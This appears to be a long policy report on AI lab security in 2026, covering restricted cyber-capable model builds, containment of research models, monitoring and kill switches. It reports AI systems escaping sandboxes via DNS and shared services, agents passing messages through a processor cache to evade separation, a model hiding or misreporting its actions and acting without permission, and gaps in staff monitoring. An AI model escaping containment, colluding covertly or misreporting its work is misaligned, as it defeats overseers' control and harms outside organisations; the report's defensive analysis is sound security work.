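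Some evidence suggests that selected defenders used their time. Large US companies in Project Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to foreign firms without access. Mediafax quotes a second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, in which the increase was about 40%. This figure is probably closer to the true effect because the firms being compared are more alike. Outside bug hunters also moved from the Glasswing companies' software to that of other firms, so those firms may have benefited too.

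Pesoli and colleagues argue that the shortage is now of people to check reports of flaws and to review and release fixes. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a data transfer tool that much other software relies on, planned a month off from reviewing reports. Giving outsiders more access would add to the reports awaiting review, which weakens the case for opening up quickly. A delay also protects less software than one might expect from the number of flaws found, because the same shortage slows the fixes.

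Users then have to install the fix. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Any fix that a restricted model helps to write can therefore guide an attacker who has an open-weight model.

A delay protects a piece of software only if the gap is longer than the time defenders need to get access, find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Suppose that access and searching take one month, repairs two, and installation another two. The gap then has to exceed five months, which is in the middle of the current estimates. These durations are only illustrative, but they suggest some rough limits:

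- **Under three months**, only organisations that can fix and update software as fast as Mozilla would finish in time. That is too little to justify keeping everyone else out.
- **Four to seven months**, the present gap, is enough for large software companies and some open-source projects. Restriction is worth its cost for the strongest exploit-writing builds, but not for log analysis or simple searches for flaws.
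- **A year or more** would also give hospitals, utilities and other slow updaters a reasonable chance.

A wider gap between restricted and open-weight models makes restriction more effective, but also more harmful to honest defenders who can't get access, because their open-weight substitute is worse. The approval process therefore matters at least as much as the gap. If a vetted defender waits two months for an account, a five-month lead has shrunk to three before the work begins.

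## August to December 2026: new rules inside the companies

Outside defenders have to apply for a model with reduced safeguards, but a developer's own staff can use one before the public safeguards exist. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published by Transformer soon after the July breach at Hugging Face, warned that a malicious employee could use such a model to carry out a major cyberattack or to pass its weights to a foreign government. OpenAI had also just disclosed that an unreleased model, told to keep its benchmark results private, had hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub.

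From August, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the rules for models that no customer could use yet. OpenAI changed more, partly because its policy requires more once a model becomes good enough at hacking.

### What a "Critical" rating requires

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High to have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development.

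OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for this level.

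The rule starts so early because a model learns to hack during training. Classifiers and identity checks come later, when the company prepares the model for customers. In the meantime, the model can attack outside systems, and a thief who copied it would get all its capabilities.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it said the model had reached that threshold and that it would release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

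### The August pause

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI had paused every research run in which a leading model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each job before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about how its models behaved. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

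During the pause, OpenAI removed shared services that agents might be able to exploit, like the one they had misused in July. It also isolated untrusted code more strongly and cut the number of people and programs with permanent privileges. OpenAI moved its safety research to a secure environment first, and many jobs were still waiting for one in mid-August.

The new monitoring begins with classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of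 the work it covers.

That deadline corrects one of the clearest mistakes of the summer. In June, staff received an alert and let the test continue, whereas the new rule makes doubt a reason to stop.

### The escape of 20 September

The August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model, still in training, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to get limited internet access and reach another company's chatbot. The automatic stop also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

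The model did far less damage than the July agents, but its escape is stronger evidence that isolation is difficult. In July OpenAI did not fully understand what its agents were doing. By September it was looking for this kind of behaviour and had spent weeks rebuilding its systems to stop it.

After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for services that handle performance measurements, logs and logins. It then told AI agents to attack these services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service, and that each flaw gave them some form of internet access. Even a service that only collects logs can give an agent a way out if it can contact the outside world.

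METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity, and it notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face breach was the worst known case among many.

### Training without the live internet

When training resumed, OpenAI cut it off from the live internet altogether. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, separates the model's work from the hardware. A network perimeter cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

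OpenAI sells agents that use websites for customers, so its models still need to learn how to browse. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built so that agents can practise using a browser without visiting real sites. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

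Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually attack these barriers. They try to reach the internet, break out of their environment, or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. Some escaped from their virtual machines through flaws that OpenAI has since fixed and disclosed.

Other agents communicated through a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs can share. One agent changed which data was in the cache, and another measured how long data took to load, since cached data loads faster. This let them pass information without a network connection. OpenAI added checks to its monitoring for signs that models are trying to collaborate.

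These tests are much better evidence than a diagram of the barriers, because the attackers have the same kind of skill as the models OpenAI needs to contain. But a new model may find an escape route that earlier models missed, so OpenAI has to keep testing, and it still needs monitoring in case a barrier fails.

### Control Room

In July OpenAI had trouble finding every copy of the research model that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model and can stop any of them.

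*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the process. A researcher's program requests an ID for its job. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a command to mark the ID as terminated, and the engine rejects all later requests.

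The engine briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests, so a halt can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce this to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the engine denies every request. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers constantly change their own code, and a badly written experiment could otherwise lack a working stop.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers an intervention. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take their full 30 minutes to assess it, a model could continue for about an hour. The July agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers, so stopping them after an hour would have prevented most of that damage, but an hour might be too slow for a better hacker. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so any program an agent has already started on someone else's server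 will keep running.

### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is under control. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

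Only six weeks later, OpenAI was describing an approved safety case as a requirement, so the documents it approves are probably less thorough than those a nuclear regulator would expect. But researchers must at least explain, before a run begins, why it should be safe.

A model must also pass a safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | What OpenAI relies on more |
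|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers and automated tests | A sandbox, with no live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI staff, for practical work | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | The model's own behaviour, system controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Whatever the product and customer allow | The model's own behaviour and system controls |

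The first review matters most for a version with reduced safeguards. Once staff can connect a model to OpenAI's code and internal messages, the model is much less isolated, and its mistakes or a dishonest employee can expose the company's secrets. OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It also sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later releases. These faults would be particularly serious in a cyber version, because its users depend on it to stay within an authorised target and report honestly what it did there.

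#### Outside assessors

OpenAI's staff write the safety cases, and its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. To add an outside check, the company agreed on 16 November to let four organisations work inside it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect such attempts. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential details, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

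thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give them the same access as employees. The agreements provide only the access that each assessment needs. That should be enough to test a specific claim about a monitor. It is less suited to finding a problem that nobody at OpenAI has thought of, like the setting that had disabled Anthropic's biological filters.

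### Model 2 and Anthropic's monitoring of its staff

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that only its staff would use. thezvi quotes Anthropic's view that the improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 and was not slowing model development generally.

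If Model 2 stays inside the company, no customer can misuse it or lose a login to it. Protecting the model then depends on Anthropic's staff, security and monitoring of internal use. In that monitoring, older Claude models read samples of what staff and their agents do, and rud.is gives the report's figures for it.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answers from common agent software | Output only | All |
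| Other reasoning and answers with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other programmed requests with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Another system filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 cases a week.

These shares are adequate for some kinds of misuse and very low for others. If the monitor samples actions independently, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten high-impact actions that an agent takes through common coding software. It has only about a 10% chance of reading any of 50 harmful requests that someone sends through software they wrote themselves. An employee who wanted to misuse Model 2 would therefore have good reason to avoid the usual tools.

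Anthropic also acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all agents and was simple to switch off. It described these weaknesses in detail only in an unredacted version of the report. Withholding the details from outsiders is sensible, but employees may already know how to switch the monitoring off.

Anthropic made other changes after finding its own break-ins. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and asked unreleased models to try to escape. In earlier tests it had found models exploiting badly configured sandboxes, although none had compromised an outside system that way. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. It designed the classifier so that training would not reward a model for evading it.

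#### The Cyber Verification Program

While Anthropic tightened its rules for staff, it gave more outsiders access to Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, by adding it to the Cyber Verification Program, which security teams can apply to join.

This shortens the wait for defenders outside Project Glasswing, but it gives Anthropic more accounts to protect. Some members can use the model with zero data retention, so Anthropic may have a better record of an employee using an ordinary coding agent than of an outside customer using its restricted model.

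### An arrest and an intrusion

Two cases in October tested how well the companies protected themselves from people. An OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

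Even if the accusation is true, the recorder could not have copied a model, but it could have captured plans, security weaknesses or research ideas. RAND warns that a thief can take this kind of knowledge from a short conversation. Two-person approval for access to weights does not prevent someone from recording a meeting.

The intruders at Anthropic were researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up. They said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations with its models.

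Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both agree that the intrusion happened, but they disagree about how serious it was.

As in April, the attackers got in through a supplier, and the separation between business systems and model weights apparently held. But a criminal who knows from the stolen details which companies are customers can send their staff more convincing phishing messages, and could obtain the login of someone with trusted access.

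### AISI's hardest network

On 1 December AISI published a result that makes all of these protections more important. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models took over AISI's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July breach, had never done so.

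AISI had strengthened the network's defences and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until April.

The conditions favoured the attackers because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company might notice an intruder and shut it out, as Hugging Face did. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company, but AISI says it supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

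An ordinary customer can't easily get this performance, because Astra's public safeguards stop nearly all exploit writing. A thief with the weights, or an employee with an unguarded build, could bypass most of them. The cost of $168 an attempt would not stop a thief who already had the computers to run the model.

### When the findings are as sensitive as the model

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were restricting access to details of weaknesses their models had helped to find in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. According to OpenAI's version of their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on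 what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview helped to find. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The paper also describes a new attack on a version of the very widely used cipher AES with fewer scrambling steps. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without giving criminals anything to attack.

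The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Leaking such a finding can be as dangerous as leaking a model's weights. Like an exploit, a finding is also far easier to steal than weights, because the description of a mathematical attack might fit on a few pages. Anyone who reads it no longer needs the model that found the attack, and the leak can't be undone.

Weak algorithms are also harder to fix than most software flaws. Mozilla can fix Firefox by sending its users a new version, but every product that uses a weak algorithm has to switch to another, and old equipment may never do so. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to move to the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which these weaknesses do not affect, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If a weakness lets an attacker decrypt messages, changing the algorithm will not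 protect those the attacker has already recorded.

A stolen model would stay useful for longer than a stolen discovery, but someone who steals a finished discovery doesn't have to run a model and find something first.

The announcement gives attackers more reason to look for the weakness, because they now know it exists. The names and dates that the companies withheld would also have narrowed the search. But the companies could hardly have stayed silent, because organisations need a reason to replace their cryptography sooner. The companies also argued that other laboratories could make the same discoveries, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

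If open-weight models trail by the same four to seven months in cryptography as in hacking, they could reach these results between April and July 2027, counting from the announcement. That is about when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own systems, and most other organisations will probably take longer. This estimate is optimistic because the results were discovered before the announcement, on unknown dates, so open-weight models could match them sooner.

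The companies said they had also tightened security around their most capable models, but their statement does not describe the new measures. To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*, a Greek news report, notes that the statement came soon after the Financial Times described gaps in both companies' protection against state espionage. The statement also commits both companies to stronger safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography, including on internal models, which usually have the fewest safeguards.

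## How to keep a reduced-safeguard build apart from the public model

A developer can use nine controls to keep a reduced-safeguard build apart from its public model. Most appear in lists published by Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND, and the failures of 2026 tested several. The case for a control rests on evidence if a real failure has shown what happens without it, and on judgement otherwise.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Basis |
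|---|---|---|
| Inventory with owners and expiry dates | Forgotten copies | Evidence for the inventory, judgement for expiry dates |
| Separate endpoints and credentials | Ordinary accounts reaching the build | Evidence |
| Safeguards on by default, with narrow exemptions | Wrong settings, excessive access | Evidence for the default, judgement for the approval rules |
| Logging that no exemption can switch off | Misuse that leaves no trace | Evidence |
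| Limits on outbound data | Theft of weights | Judgement |
| Test machines with no route to outside systems | Agents attacking other organisations | Evidence, the strongest of the nine |
| The same rules for contractors and cloud partners | Access through a weaker partner | Evidence for contractors, judgement for cloud partners |
| Storage rules for exploits | Theft of finished exploits | Judgement |
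| Revocation and rehearsed shutdown | Slow or failed responses | Evidence for fast revocation, mostly judgement for rehearsals |

### An inventory with owners and expiry dates

An inventory lists every copy of every build, the safeguards it lacks, the machines that run it and the people who may use it. It has to include settings as well as separate models, because Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. One named person is responsible for each build, and the build stops working on a set date unless that person renews it.

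A complete inventory would have shortened OpenAI's search in July for every copy of the research model that had attacked Hugging Face.

The inventory in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers internal models and versions fine-tuned for customers. It groups models by use and ability instead of listing each one, which is enough to judge risk but not to find and stop a particular copy. Any inventory also leaves out any model that nobody has entered. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, its central halt system.

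A reduced-safeguard build needs an owner because access rules tend to loosen over time. Carlucci and colleagues found public descriptions of the systems that enforce access rules, but not of who writes the rules. Reviewers may then approve many small exceptions one by one without noticing their combined effect. The owner should therefore have the authority to reduce access as well as extend it.

Expiry dates will sometimes interrupt work when an owner forgets to renew a build. A warning two weeks ahead would prevent most of these interruptions.

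### Separate endpoints and credentials

A reduced-safeguard build should have its own endpoint (the network address to which a customer's software sends requests), and that endpoint should reject login details for the public model. In April, a group guessed the location of Mythos Preview and apparently got in with a contractor's existing access. If the model had required separate credentials, the group would have received only an error message.

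The server can also check where a request comes from. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations even if the credentials are valid, so that an attacker can't use a stolen token from their own machines. Only devices Anthropic manages can log in to systems that hold model weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. A developer could extend these checks to the endpoint of a restricted build, but this would limit where customers could work.

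Separate endpoints also help if the build shares its weights with the public model. The developer can run the two on different servers, with no option to switch off classifiers in the public servers' software. This costs more because the restricted servers will sometimes be idle.

### Safeguards on by default, with narrow exemptions

The developer's system should apply every safeguard unless a request carries a valid exemption. The safeguards should stay on if the exemption has expired or the system can't read it. Each exemption should cover one person, one build, one subject and a fixed period. The flag that disabled Anthropic's biological filters applied to a whole stream of traffic, so it exempted about 50,000 people.

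Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions from its biological and chemical classifiers to individual employees of large customers rather than to whole organisations. It still reviews each organisation's security and vets applications manually. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. All other customers together had a few hundred, not counting government users with security clearance.

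Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to weights. Requiring two people to approve an exemption would prevent one careless or bribed employee from letting someone in, as long as the second person has no stake in the sale or the test deadline. Under the June 2025 proposal for differential access, access could end when a job is finished, such as fixing the flaws in one program.

Both rules cause delays, which can use up much of the head start that restriction is meant to give defenders. A developer could promise an answer within two working days. It could also let one person approve a 24-hour exemption in an emergency and have a second person review it afterwards.

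Automated tests can catch a wrong setting. Anthropic already tests whether new infrastructure code breaks security rules, for example by letting two machines communicate when they shouldn't. A similar test could send a forbidden request through every route to the public model several times an hour and raise an alarm if the model complies.

Such a test would have revealed the missing filters on the contractors' platforms within an hour instead of eleven months. But it would have had to cover those platforms, and Anthropic's February assessment had overlooked them.

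### Logging that no exemption can switch off

No single setting should control both blocking and logging. The best evidence for this rule is the failure that The Next Web described, in which one flag switched off both. The server should record each request before the model receives it, in a store that the build's users and administrators can't alter. An exemption stops the classifiers from blocking anything, but they keep running and record what they would have blocked.

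Records can be useful even if nobody reads them at first. In February, Anthropic wrote that it had given less priority to searching past traffic for biological misuse, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. After discovering the missing filters, it had to go back to stored transcripts to learn what the contractors had asked.

Finding misuse in the records is harder than keeping them. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. thezvi notes that a second filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real alarms. Anthropic needs such filters because its own traffic is so large. A build with a few hundred users should produce little enough traffic for another model to read all of it.

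Customers lose some privacy when records are mandatory. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the records Anthropic requires for safety monitoring could become visible to the government. The records can also contain working exploits and details of customers' security weaknesses, so they need as much protection as the exploits themselves.

### Limits on outbound data

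Anthropic caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights and prevents anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. During a security effort that began in April 2026, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The effort included reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights.

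No public case shows whether these limits would stop a thief. In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls on weights but withholds its caveats on six of them, according to rud.is, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. Anthropic also argues that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers close the easier ways to get unguarded answers. The other controls on a restricted build therefore make it more important to protect the weights.

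Limits on outbound data do almost nothing to protect exploits. Even at 10 megabits per second, a 100-kilobyte exploit takes less than a tenth of a second to copy.

### Test machines with no route to outside systems

After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, tests run in a sandbox that can connect only to the model's API. Testers keep the API key outside the sandbox, so an agent that searches its surroundings won't find it. They check the configuration before every evaluation.

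The model also helps to test its own sandbox. It first checks the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape while people watch closely. Testers instruct it to stop and report if it gets out. They run these tests with the sandbox disconnected from the internet and ideally placed inside a second sandbox. They also confirm that the tasks are solvable.

Anthropic wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment. In July, its models were falsely told that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the simulation.

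OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that block access to the internet even after one job or supporting service has been taken over. OpenAI also isolates software that an attacker could compromise through the model's output, such as a program that reads files the model writes.

OpenAI's own agents attacked its defences and found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without the monitors detecting them, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026). The result therefore depends on the monitors as well as the barriers.

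Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the monitors raised the first alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the real escape of 20 September, they raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The September result is better evidence that the monitors work, because OpenAI had not designed them with that escape in mind.

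Isolation makes research slower and more expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI later isolated its training anyway, and has acknowledged great costs and delays from its stricter security. Adler's objection is weaker for a single cyber build, because a developer can isolate the machines that test it without isolating all of its research.

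### The same rules for contractors and cloud partners

A developer should require partners to follow the same rules as its own staff, and enforce as many of those rules as it can through its own systems. A data-labelling platform, for example, should never hold a key that works on a restricted build. The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview in April got their key through a flaw in such a platform. If the key had worked only on the models they needed, the flaw would have exposed much less.

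Anthropic also follows its rules for outside testers internally. At the end of August, it was still writing similar rules for Mythos 5 partners, although they had been using the model without its cyber safeguards since June.

On another company's cloud, the developer may not be able to see who is using the model or why. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a company post on how its safety requirements apply across the services that offer its models. A developer can partly check whether its requirements are being applied by sending test requests that its rules forbid through each cloud service. No publicly known failure of a restricted build began with a cloud partner, so the case for this check rests on what happened with contractors.

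Applying the same rules to every partner will exclude some of them. A small security firm may not be able to afford isolated machines and constant monitoring, even if its researchers are excellent. The developer could rent such firms a ready-made test environment.

### Storage rules for exploits

Published controls focus on weights and access. Anthropic's rules for outside testers, for instance, don't cover what happens to an exploit after the test, even though exploits are easier to steal than weights.

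A developer could adapt some of the rules it uses for weights:

- The test system saves each exploit in an encrypted store and labels it with the flaw it uses, the person responsible and the state of the repair.
- Testers run exploits inside the isolated environment. Copying one out requires a reason and a second person's approval.
- Reports to software maintainers include a working exploit only if they need one to confirm or fix the flaw.
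- Once users have had time to install the patch, the person responsible deletes the exploit or moves it to a collection for testing future versions.

The same rules should cover logs and transcripts, which may contain the exploit in full. Unpatched flaws need the strictest protection.

The precedents come from outside AI. Peter Williams had authorised access to the exploits he sold, so encryption alone wouldn't have stopped him. Requiring a second person to approve each copy might have stopped him, and would at least have created a record of what he took. Waiting for approval would annoy honest researchers, who often have to send evidence to a maintainer quickly.

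### Revocation and rehearsed shutdown

The developer has to be able to detect when something is wrong and cancel one account, one exemption or the whole build. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal markets for stolen API keys, particularly keys belonging to organisations with exemptions. When they find one, Anthropic can cancel it even if the customer hasn't noticed the theft.

OpenAI has Control Room for research jobs, although CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. Raj reports that OpenAI already had ways to take models that customers use offline.

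Rehearsals would show whether a shutdown works. Staff could stop a harmless job without warning, preferably at night or while the usual manager is away, and measure the time from the first alert to the last output. They would then check every location in the inventory and confirm that old keys no longer work. An automatic stop failed during OpenAI's September escape, so a developer shouldn't assume that an emergency system will work, although rehearsals might not have revealed that particular fault.

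Rehearsals interrupt work, and revoking access quickly will sometimes cut off an honest defender. A developer can reduce the harm by suspending an account first and deleting it only after an investigation.

### A worked example: 200 testers and 30 staff

Suppose a developer gives 200 vetted testers at outside companies and 30 of its own staff access to a build that writes exploits. One of the testers has to check whether a water company's control software is safe.

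| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tester's employer applies for 30 days of access. It names her, the software and the test network, and provides the water company's written permission. |
| 3 | The build's owner and a security officer approve the request. She receives a credential that works only with her physical security key, on her work laptop and through her employer's network. |
| 4 | She starts work. The server checks the exemption and records each request before passing it on. The biology and chemistry classifiers still block her requests as usual. |
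| 20 | An exploit works. The test system puts it in the encrypted store, and she reports the flaw to the software's maker. |
| 26 | The server warns her and her employer that access will end in a week. |
| 33 | Nobody has renewed the exemption, so the credential stops working. The records and the exploit stay in storage until their own deletion dates. |

The 30 staff go through the same process. Being allowed to use the build doesn't give them access to its weights, which only a few engineers can request.

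#### A stolen account

A thief who copies the tester's credential can't use it on another computer, because the server also checks the device and network. These checks don't help if the thief controls her laptop while she is logged in. The developer then has to notice requests about software not listed in her application, or an unusual amount of work, and suspend the account.

Expiry limits how long a thief has access. If the theft happens on a random day, a 30-day exemption has 15 days left on average, while a one-year exemption has six months. But 15 days is about as long as the contractors had Mythos Preview, so expiry alone isn't enough. The thief also keeps any exploits obtained before the suspension.

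#### A wrong setting

If an engineer accidentally attaches the exemption to the public model's traffic, the classifiers stay on, because the public servers' software has no option to switch them off. If the mistake is in that software instead, the next automated test gets an answer to a forbidden request and raises an alarm.

Customers may receive unguarded answers until the developer closes any route from the public service to the reduced-safeguard build, and a route left out of testing could stay open for months. Logging lets the developer find out afterwards who used it. If the build has separate weights, the public servers don't hold its extra skills.

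#### A dishonest employee

One of the 30 staff wants to sell exploits. This employee is already approved to use the build and asks it for exploits as part of the job. The best protection is the encrypted store, because copying an exploit out requires a colleague's approval and leaves a record. Taking the weights would require separate approval and a long transfer.

An employee can still photograph a screen, remember how a flaw works or persuade a colleague to help. The developer can reduce this risk by giving fewer people access and checking whether the exploits they request match their work, but can't eliminate it.

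#### An agent that leaves its task

If a staff member gives an agent a test that it can't complete, the agent may start looking for other machines. In a milder case at OpenAI, an internal agent found that a resource it had been using was missing. It logged in to other machines belonging to the same employee and tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines. OpenAI's new monitoring missed this when the company replayed the case, although OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity.

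In the example, the test machine has no route to other systems, so the agent's attempts to reach them fail. A monitor that has been given the limits of the task ends the run and alerts a person. The monitor Anthropic uses in its own tests blocks the suspicious action before it happens. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox might still get out, and stopping the model wouldn't stop programs it had already started elsewhere.

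The tester has a harder problem if the water company wants her to test its live network, because her agent then needs a real connection. A firewall should let the agent reach only the addresses the company has approved. That protects everyone else, but the agent could still damage the company's own systems.

### Why the number of accounts matters

If each account independently has the same chance *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table illustrates this with an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000 over the life of the build, because no developer has published a real figure.

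| Accounts | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| 200 | About 2% |
| 10,000 | About 63% |
| 50,000 | Over 99% |

The middle row matches the largest set of exemptions in Anthropic's February report, and the last row roughly matches the number of people who used its unfiltered feedback platforms. To keep the risk at 2% with 50,000 accounts, the developer would have to reduce the chance for each account to about 1 in 2.5 million.

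Real accounts aren't independent. Thousands of them may depend on the same login system. For the same *p*, this makes it less likely that at least one account is compromised, but a single flaw in the login system could expose them all.

A developer with 200 accounts can reasonably try to prevent every compromise, but one with 50,000 should assume that someone has already stolen an account and limit what each account can do, as Anthropic does with Claude Security.

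### What the customer has to control

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a company isn't ready for cyber AI just because a supplier has admitted it. The developer usually can't see what happens on the tester's laptop, what her contract covers or where an exploit goes after she downloads it.

The customer has to decide which employees use the build and on which systems. The customer should also remove an employee's access on the day they leave, and require a second person to approve attacks on live targets. Tech Jacks Solutions, a cybersecurity news site, recommends multifactor login, keys with as few permissions as possible, and alerts for unusual volumes of use or activity outside working hours.

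It also advises customers who suspect misuse to save the key's details, 90 days of connection logs and the cloud provider's access records before replacing the key. Replacing it first can destroy evidence of what an intruder did, but waiting gives the intruder more time. If the developer's system allows it, the customer can disable the key immediately, save the records and then issue a new key.

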